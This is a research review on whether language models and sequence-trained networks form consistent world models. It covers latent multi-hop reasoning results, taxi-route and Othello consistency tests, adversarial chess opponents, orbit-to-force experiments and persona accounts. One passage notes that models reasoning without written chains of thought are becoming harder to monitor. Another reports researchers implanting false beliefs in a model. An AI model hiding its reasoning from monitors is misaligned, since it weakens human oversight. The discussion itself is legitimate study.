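In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) tested later models on real facts that are unlikely to appear together. The models had to immediately answer questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died?"

| Model | Two lookups | Three lookups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
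| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

None of the models did much better than chance with four lookups. The figures for Claude and Gemini were measured with filler after the question, a count from 1 to 300. Without it, their scores for two lookups were 17% and 46%. Filler gives the network more positions at which to try lookups in parallel, but it can't send information back to an earlier layer. Gemini's scores are less certain, because its reasoning can't be switched off and Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly. He thinks there is a bit under a 10% chance that this greatly inflated the scores.

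Another of his tests fits the idea that a lookup can come too late. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly added two remembered numbers, such as a person's age at death and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote, 85.7% of the time. It can look up both numbers at once. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number was the sum, which requires another lookup after the addition, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini's fell from 89.0% to 36.0%.

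GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, seems to have moved the limit again. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Rohan Subramani compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol. One group of questions asked for the element whose atomic number is the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor has given his name to an airport. The questions differed in how far back the chain began:

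| How the question identifies the airport's city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm given only as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani suspects this is because Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers more than once. A lookup that came too late on one loop could then succeed on the next. That fits the layer account well, though he reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence rather than the loops. He used only 24 prompts and describes the study as unsystematic, but the gaps are large.

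### The network and the agent

Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of Greenblatt's questions right when it could reason in writing. Whether a fact learned in one place reaches the rest therefore depends on what counts as the agent. Facts often don't reach each other in a single pass through the network, but far more do if the agent is the whole system, including what it writes and then reads. People who assume that capable agents have one world model rarely specify which of these they mean.

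Written reasoning helps most when the question sets out the steps. To answer "Where was Russ's spouse born?", the system can find the spouse and then the birthplace, and it has already learned to do both lookups in training. "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" doesn't set out any steps. The system could go through famous actors and check each one's mother, but that is slow and only works if it thinks of the right actor. In everyday work there may be no question at all. An agent that has read about a closed bridge must realise that the closure matters when it plans a delivery the following week.

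A model that writes out conflicting facts together also won't necessarily settle on the right one. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false beliefs in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason, and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. The extra reasoning made almost no difference. In one case, the model noted that 350°F was the common advice for cakes and still settled on 450°F. The researchers had worked hard to implant these beliefs, and they suspect that current training gives models little reason to question what they firmly believe. But the result is some evidence against the idea that a system will repair its own world model just by thinking for longer.

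Unity through reasoning may often be enough when the question is what an agent can do. Ruthenis's planner must be able to query any part of what the agent knows, and a system that writes down one result and uses it to find the next comes close to that. Rayo and Elga's standard for rational people also requires only gradual unification. Such an agent could carry out a long plan that depends on facts from many fields, even if its network couldn't combine any two of them in one pass.

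This is not enough for someone who wants to read, edit or extract a world model. The weights may store whom Russ married and that person's birthplace, but not represent where Russ's spouse was born until the system combines the two facts. Someone extracting the stored facts would therefore also need the procedure that connects them. After an edit to one fact, the system would have to work out the consequences through later reasoning, and those conclusions would be lost with the text unless the system saved them.

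A model that can reach a conclusion only by writing out its reasoning is easier to monitor, because people can read what it writes. This is partly why Balesni and colleagues studied two-step questions. This safety advantage is shrinking. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, could answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes, and that the length of question models could answer at this rate had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

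## Whether a model's predictions fit one possible world

A system's predictions are consistent if they could all be true of one possible world, even if the system hasn't connected all its facts. Consistency is hard to check in a language model's statements about medicine or history, because nobody can list everything that could be true together. It is easier to check in a board game or a street network, where an ordinary program can work out every legal continuation. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used such worlds to test whether neural networks trained on sequences had learned the rules behind them.

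One test compares a network's predictions after different sequences of turns. If two routes end at the same place, the network should predict that the same turns are possible next. If they end at different places, it should predict that some continuation is possible after one route but not the other.

### A map of four blocks

Here is a street map of four blocks with nine corners. The arrow marks a one-way street on which cars can drive only west.

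```
A --- B --- C      north
|     |     |        ^
D --- E <-- F        |
|     |     |
G --- H --- I
```

Suppose every route starts at G. Driving north and then east leads to E, and so does driving east and then north. From E, a car can go north, south or west, however it got there. If a network allows a turn to the west after the first route but forbids it after the second, its predictions can't fit any map on which the two routes meet. (They could fit a stranger map, since logic alone doesn't stop the two routes from ending in different places. The test is whether the predictions fit a world of the right kind.)

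Routes to E and F are harder to distinguish because both corners have the same three exits. A test that checked only the next turn would miss a network that confused them. The differences appear after two turns. A driver can go west twice only from F, and can go north then east, south then east, or west then east only from E.

Vafa and colleagues score a network on such differences in two ways:

recall = real differences the network makes / all real differences

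precision = real differences the network makes / all differences it makes

Suppose the network handles the first two of E's three combinations correctly but allows "west then east" from both corners. Its recall is 2/3. If it also wrongly forbids "north then west" from F, it makes three distinctions between the corners, and only two are real, so its precision is also 2/3. Two routes to the same place have no real differences, so the network scores 1 if it makes no distinctions between them and 0 if it makes any.

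The number of legal predictions can be a very poor guide to these scores. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A network with nearly perfect next-token predictions may therefore have learned nothing about the board, although one with perfect predictions would fit the rules exactly.

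### A network's map of Manhattan

The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They didn't have the drivers' routes, so they generated three sets. The first contained the shortest routes, the second the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third routes that wandered at random. The networks learned to predict the next compass direction from the origin, the destination and the directions so far.

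All three networks seemed to know the city. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they produced for new pairs of places were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. They did much worse on the new tests:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersections a probe identified | Same place, same continuations | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
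| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Random wandering | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no network was perfect. A linear probe could usually read the taxi's location from the activations, but the next turns the network predicted as possible still depended on the route the taxi had taken there.

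Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied. Their program kept all the real intersections and added a false street only when real streets couldn't account for a route. Even for the network trained on random wandering, the map included streets labelled north-west that headed east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. For comparison, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors don't fully explain the network's map. Drawing this map doesn't show that the network contains it, since the program had to choose where to put each false street.

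The scores in the table are probably a little too harsh. A network counts as allowing a turn if it gives the turn a probability above 1%, so it can fail the same-place test by giving a turn 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another. Training on shortest routes can also teach a network to give a low probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination.

A test with detours avoids both problems. The researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones and checked whether it could still complete a legal route. When they replaced 1% of turns, the success rate of the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, it fell to 8%. The training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so at the 1% rate only about a third of routes would include a detour. This suggests that one unexpected turn usually made the network fail. The network trained on random wandering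 still succeeded 97% of the time when they replaced half its turns, although it had failed half of the same-place tests.

People can also find their way with inconsistent mental maps, as they did in Warren and colleagues' wormhole mazes. But a person who takes a wrong turn can look at the street, whereas these networks received only the list of turns.

### How much the training data matter

The three taxi networks show that training data can matter a great deal. Random routes include every kind of wrong turn, so a network trained on them can learn what is possible afterwards, whereas the shortest routes include no wrong turns.

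Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between the two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained. In this case, the same-place test used different openings that lead to the same board. The network trained on random games scored 0.98, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with other legal ones, the first network completed 97% of games legally and the second only 5%. Good players avoid both bad and illegal moves, so a network that learns from their games has trouble telling the two apart.

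However, the random data sets were also much larger. One taxi network was trained on 91 million random routes and the other on 2.9 million shortest routes, and there were far fewer championship games than random ones. The differences in results could therefore come from the kind of data, the amount, or both.

The taxi results may not carry over to current models, because the networks were small by today's standards, with at most 1.5 billion weights, and were trained on only one kind of data. A shared representation is more useful to a model with many different tasks. But Manhattan is also much smaller than the world people write about. The third training set contained nearly half a million tokens for every street on the map, far more than any language model's training data will contain about most streets.

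### Opponents that look for mistakes

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested chess networks without a probability threshold. They trained 24 small networks, using six sets of games and four training methods. Three sets contained random games, and the other three contained games played by strong computer programs or people. An opponent then played white against each network, making only legal moves, and won if the network replied with an illegal one.

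The most effective opponent tried each of its legal moves *a* and looked at the network's probabilities for every illegal reply *b*. It then chose

a* = the legal move a with the largest value of max p(b | game so far, a)

In other words, it looked for the position in which the network came closest to playing one particular illegal move.

None of the 24 networks reliably avoided illegal moves. In ordinary tests, the networks trained on the largest data sets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. But one of them, trained on next-token prediction with ten million random games, made an illegal move in 97% of games against this opponent, in 67% against an opponent that played random legal moves, and in 17% when white played the moves to which the network gave the highest probability.

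An opponent that searches for mistakes can make rare flaws look common, so the 97% shows only that the network's rules have gaps. The 67% is more serious, because an opponent that moves at random isn't looking for those gaps. But some of these failures may have another cause. Many of the networks became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest game in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't represent the board independently of the game's length. It could also come from the networks' GPT-2 design, which learns a separate code for each position in a sequence and so has no trained codes for positions beyond those in the training data.

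These results also complicate the case for training on random games. With 500,000 training games of each kind, the network trained on random games made an illegal move in 95% of its games against the random opponent, compared with 82% for the one trained on high-quality games. More data of either kind helped. The network trained on 16 million human games seemed fairly robust when games began with openings from its training data, losing only about 38% of them to the strongest opponent. When Balogh and Jelasity began games with 60 random moves instead, it lost 86%. They suspect that a network trained on good play looks sound because it steers games towards familiar positions.

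They also fitted linear probes to read the board from a network's activations, and had another opponent choose moves that made the probe's reading as inaccurate as possible. The network trained on human games sometimes played illegal moves against this opponent. Only 19% of those moves were legal on the probe's board, and the rest were illegal there too. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board has little causal role in most of their networks' predictions. This seems to conflict with Karvonen's successful interventions in a chess network, but Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, and a network may have finished using the board by then.

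### From orbits to forces

A network could make consistent predictions about one task and still fail to apply the same model to another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a network on one task and then giving it a small amount of data about a new one. Many rules fit a small data set, so the rule the network learns reveals its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some rules rather than others. If it has learned a model of the world, it should tend to learn rules that depend on the state of that world.

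Their main example comes from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses and could predict where they would be, but he couldn't explain why. Isaac Newton later derived these orbits from a law that also applied to many other problems. It gives the force between the sun, with mass m₁, and a planet, with mass m₂, at a distance r:

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the planets' positions. It predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, using the correct forces for 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

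Next, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted its answers. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. One of them was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which doesn't depend on the distance at all. When the researchers instead gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

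Vafa and colleagues describe the network as behaving as if it used a different law for each sample, but the evidence is weaker than this description suggests. All five samples were drawn at random from the same test set, and the same trained network made all the predictions. The formulas more likely change between samples because no short formula describes the network's predictions well. The network still failed to learn Newton's law.

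There is also a reason why predicting orbits might not teach a network about forces. Dividing the force by the planet's mass gives its acceleration:

a = F / m₂ = G m₁ / r²

The planets in these simulations were too light to move the sun noticeably, so a planet's mass cancels out of the equation for its orbit. Two planets of very different mass could follow the same orbit, and the network could predict that orbit without learning which was heavier. It had to infer the masses from a few examples of the force, whereas the method that recovered Newton's law was given them.

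Vafa and colleagues' additional experiments partly answer this objection. They trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move and their motion reveals their masses. The search again found a wrong formula, F ∝ m₁ / eʳ. In the first experiment with our own solar system, they had also scaled the forces so that the planet's mass made no difference. The network therefore seems to predict orbits in a way that doesn't extend easily to forces. Kepler's ellipses would have the same limitation, even though they are consistent.

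#### What carries over from Othello

The same method gave a more mixed result for Othello. The researchers labelled boards 0 or 1 at random and gave each network 100 examples. A network that had learned to base its predictions on the board should give the same label to different openings that lead to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1, about the same as an untrained one.

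It also tended to confuse different boards that had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained networks to draw the board, the drawings often contained mistakes but still implied the correct legal moves. The networks had apparently kept mainly the information needed to predict the next move. Shai and colleagues, by contrast, found that a transformer can keep distinctions that make no difference to its next prediction. Both findings could be true, because a network may represent a distinction without relying on it when it learns something new from a few examples.

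With more data, a transformer trained from scratch to say which player had more discs on an Othello board was right 75% of the time, while one that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time. Something the second transformer had already learned about the board helped it with a new question. Across five kinds of network, those with a stronger bias towards the true board tended to do better on such questions.

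### Many narrow rules

One might expect these failures from networks that rely on many separate heuristics. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post by Karvonen and three others, found evidence that an Othello network computes the contents of the board from many independent rules, each covering only a small part of it. For example, one rule might be that if the opponent has just played A4 and already has a disc on C4, and the player has a disc on B4, then B4 changes colour. The network would need similar rules for other squares and directions.

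The network's representation of the board also grows stronger and weaker repeatedly across the layers, as it would if different rules kept adding evidence for and against each disc. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a single compact algorithm, but they thought a collection of rules was the best explanation.

A commenter on the post argued that this may be close to the best that such a network can do. An ordinary program can apply one rule to every square by running it in a loop. A transformer with eight layers can't loop, so it may have to store copies of the rule for different squares. If the rules are all versions of the same rule, the whole list could be described in a few lines, so a long list isn't necessarily a sign of disorder.

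Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, make a similar claim about how language models do arithmetic. They sorted neurons by the heuristic each seemed to follow. For example, they classified one neuron as responding when the result of a calculation lies between 4 and 6. It raises the scores of the answers "5", "05" and "005", but also of unrelated numbers such as 948. A rule like this can't do arithmetic alone, but a model can combine many such rules, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku combined two partial results in its addition.

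A collection of narrow rules can produce predictions that fit one possible world if the rules cover enough cases. The Othello network trained on random games passed Vafa and colleagues' tests almost perfectly, even though networks of this kind seem to use many narrow rules to work out the board. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show that a network has one compact model. However, the rules can fail separately, and a mistake in one might affect only a few positions. Ordinary tests would rarely include those positions, but an opponent looking for mistakes could find them.

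### Language models and longer tasks

Vafa and colleagues also gave their first set of tests to eight language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. The statements "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3" imply the same seating, so a solver should accept the same further statements after either one. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements determined where everyone sat. But it scored only 0.21 on treating equivalent sets of statements alike, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53.

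The models could reason in writing, so they could have checked their answers. There are only six ways to seat three people, and a model that listed them could avoid every contradiction. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do this more reliably.

The orbit test included three newer models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's path and ten values of the force, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the models weren't told that the numbers were forces, so a model that had learned Newton's law might still have failed to apply it.

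An agent on a long task must track a world that changes as it acts. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) had language models keep a written record of the current state in three simulated environments, including a building with keys, switches and locked doors. One part of the system used this record to choose actions, and another updated it after each action. Song and Cai compared the record with the true state at every step, for up to 40 steps.

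Small increases in the number of things to track could cause a sudden drop in success. In a puzzle about moving objects between rooms, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded at size 5 and never succeeded at size 20 or more. In failed attempts near this boundary, the record usually became seriously inaccurate first, typically two steps before the agent tried anything impossible.

This matters for the idea that an agent can connect its knowledge by writing it down, because an agent that plans from its notes needs them to be right. But Song and Cai tested the notes for accuracy rather than consistency, and a record can place a key in the wrong room without contradicting itself. They also didn't examine the networks' internals. And although they say that stronger models fail later, GPT-4o-mini handled larger puzzles than GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5, so the boundary may depend as much on how well a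 model suits this system as on its general ability.

All the language models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. The tests show ways a model's predictions can fail to fit one possible world, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in the strongest systems of 2026.

### Speakers who disagree

Language models also contradict themselves because they learn from text by people who believe different things. A model that continues an astronomer's lecture and a flat-earther's blog post will produce statements that can't both be true. This contradiction doesn't come from a faulty map. The model is predicting what each person will write, and both predictions can be right, because the real world contains both an astronomer who says that the Earth is round and a flat-earther who denies it.

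A speaker is therefore another hidden variable, like the hidden states that transformers track in artificial sequences. If *s* stands for the possible speakers, the probability of the next words is

p(words | context) = Σₛ p(s | context) × p(words | s, context)

Suppose a text about the boiling point of water was written by a teacher with probability 0.8 and by a joker with probability 0.2. The teacher always writes 100°C, and the joker writes 50°C half the time. A perfect predictor gives "50" a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. On average, one in ten continuations sampled from it would contradict the others, even though the predictor has no uncertainty about the boiling point.

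In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all of Anthropic, apply this idea to AI assistants. They propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. The model is like an author, whose beliefs can differ from a character's.

Marks and colleagues cite a case in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then also said that the United States has 38 states. On their account, the training made it more likely that the Assistant was a character from the nineteenth century, and the answer fits that character's world. A change in the model's own beliefs about American geography would be hard to explain, because the training was about bird names.

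#### Telling the cases apart

Marks and colleagues consider a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may have chosen the number for some other purpose, such as sending a coded message. The error reveals a gap in the author's own knowledge only if the author believes the claim or is unable to write the character any better.

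Keeping the speaker fixed is one way to distinguish the first two cases in a language model. A model that answers differently as a doctor and as a quack may just be imitating both well, but imitation is a much less convincing explanation if it gives incompatible answers as the same doctor to two versions of the same question. The seating puzzles are closer to the example of the same doctor, since the model's role stays the same and only the wording of the facts changes.

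Another test is whether the character's mistakes are consistent with each other. Someone who sincerely believes that water boils at 50°C should expect a pan of water at 60°C to be boiling. If the character expects this and other such consequences, the model is probably simulating someone with a coherent but mistaken view of the world. If the character doesn't expect the water to be boiling, either the model has failed to infer what the character should think, or it isn't representing the character's belief as a belief at all.

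Contradictions can also come from the model's picture of the Assistant, the character it plays. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 first reasoned that the equation was correct, then answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the model predicted the Assistant would both answer "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic and be knowledgeable, and couldn't combine the two. If so, the inconsistency was in its model of the Assistant rather than its model of addition.

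Researchers could separate these explanations more directly by changing the model's representation of a fact, such as where a key is, and then asking two characters about it, one who is honest and one who always lies. If both answers depended on the same representation, the honest character would name the new place and the liar would start to deny that the key was there. If only one answer changed, the answers would depend on separate representations of the key's location, and the contradiction between them would reflect a real division in the model.

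Imitation can't explain the networks' illegal chess moves or their Manhattan routes along streets that don't exist. The people and programs that produced the training data differed in skill and destination, but all their games and routes were legal.
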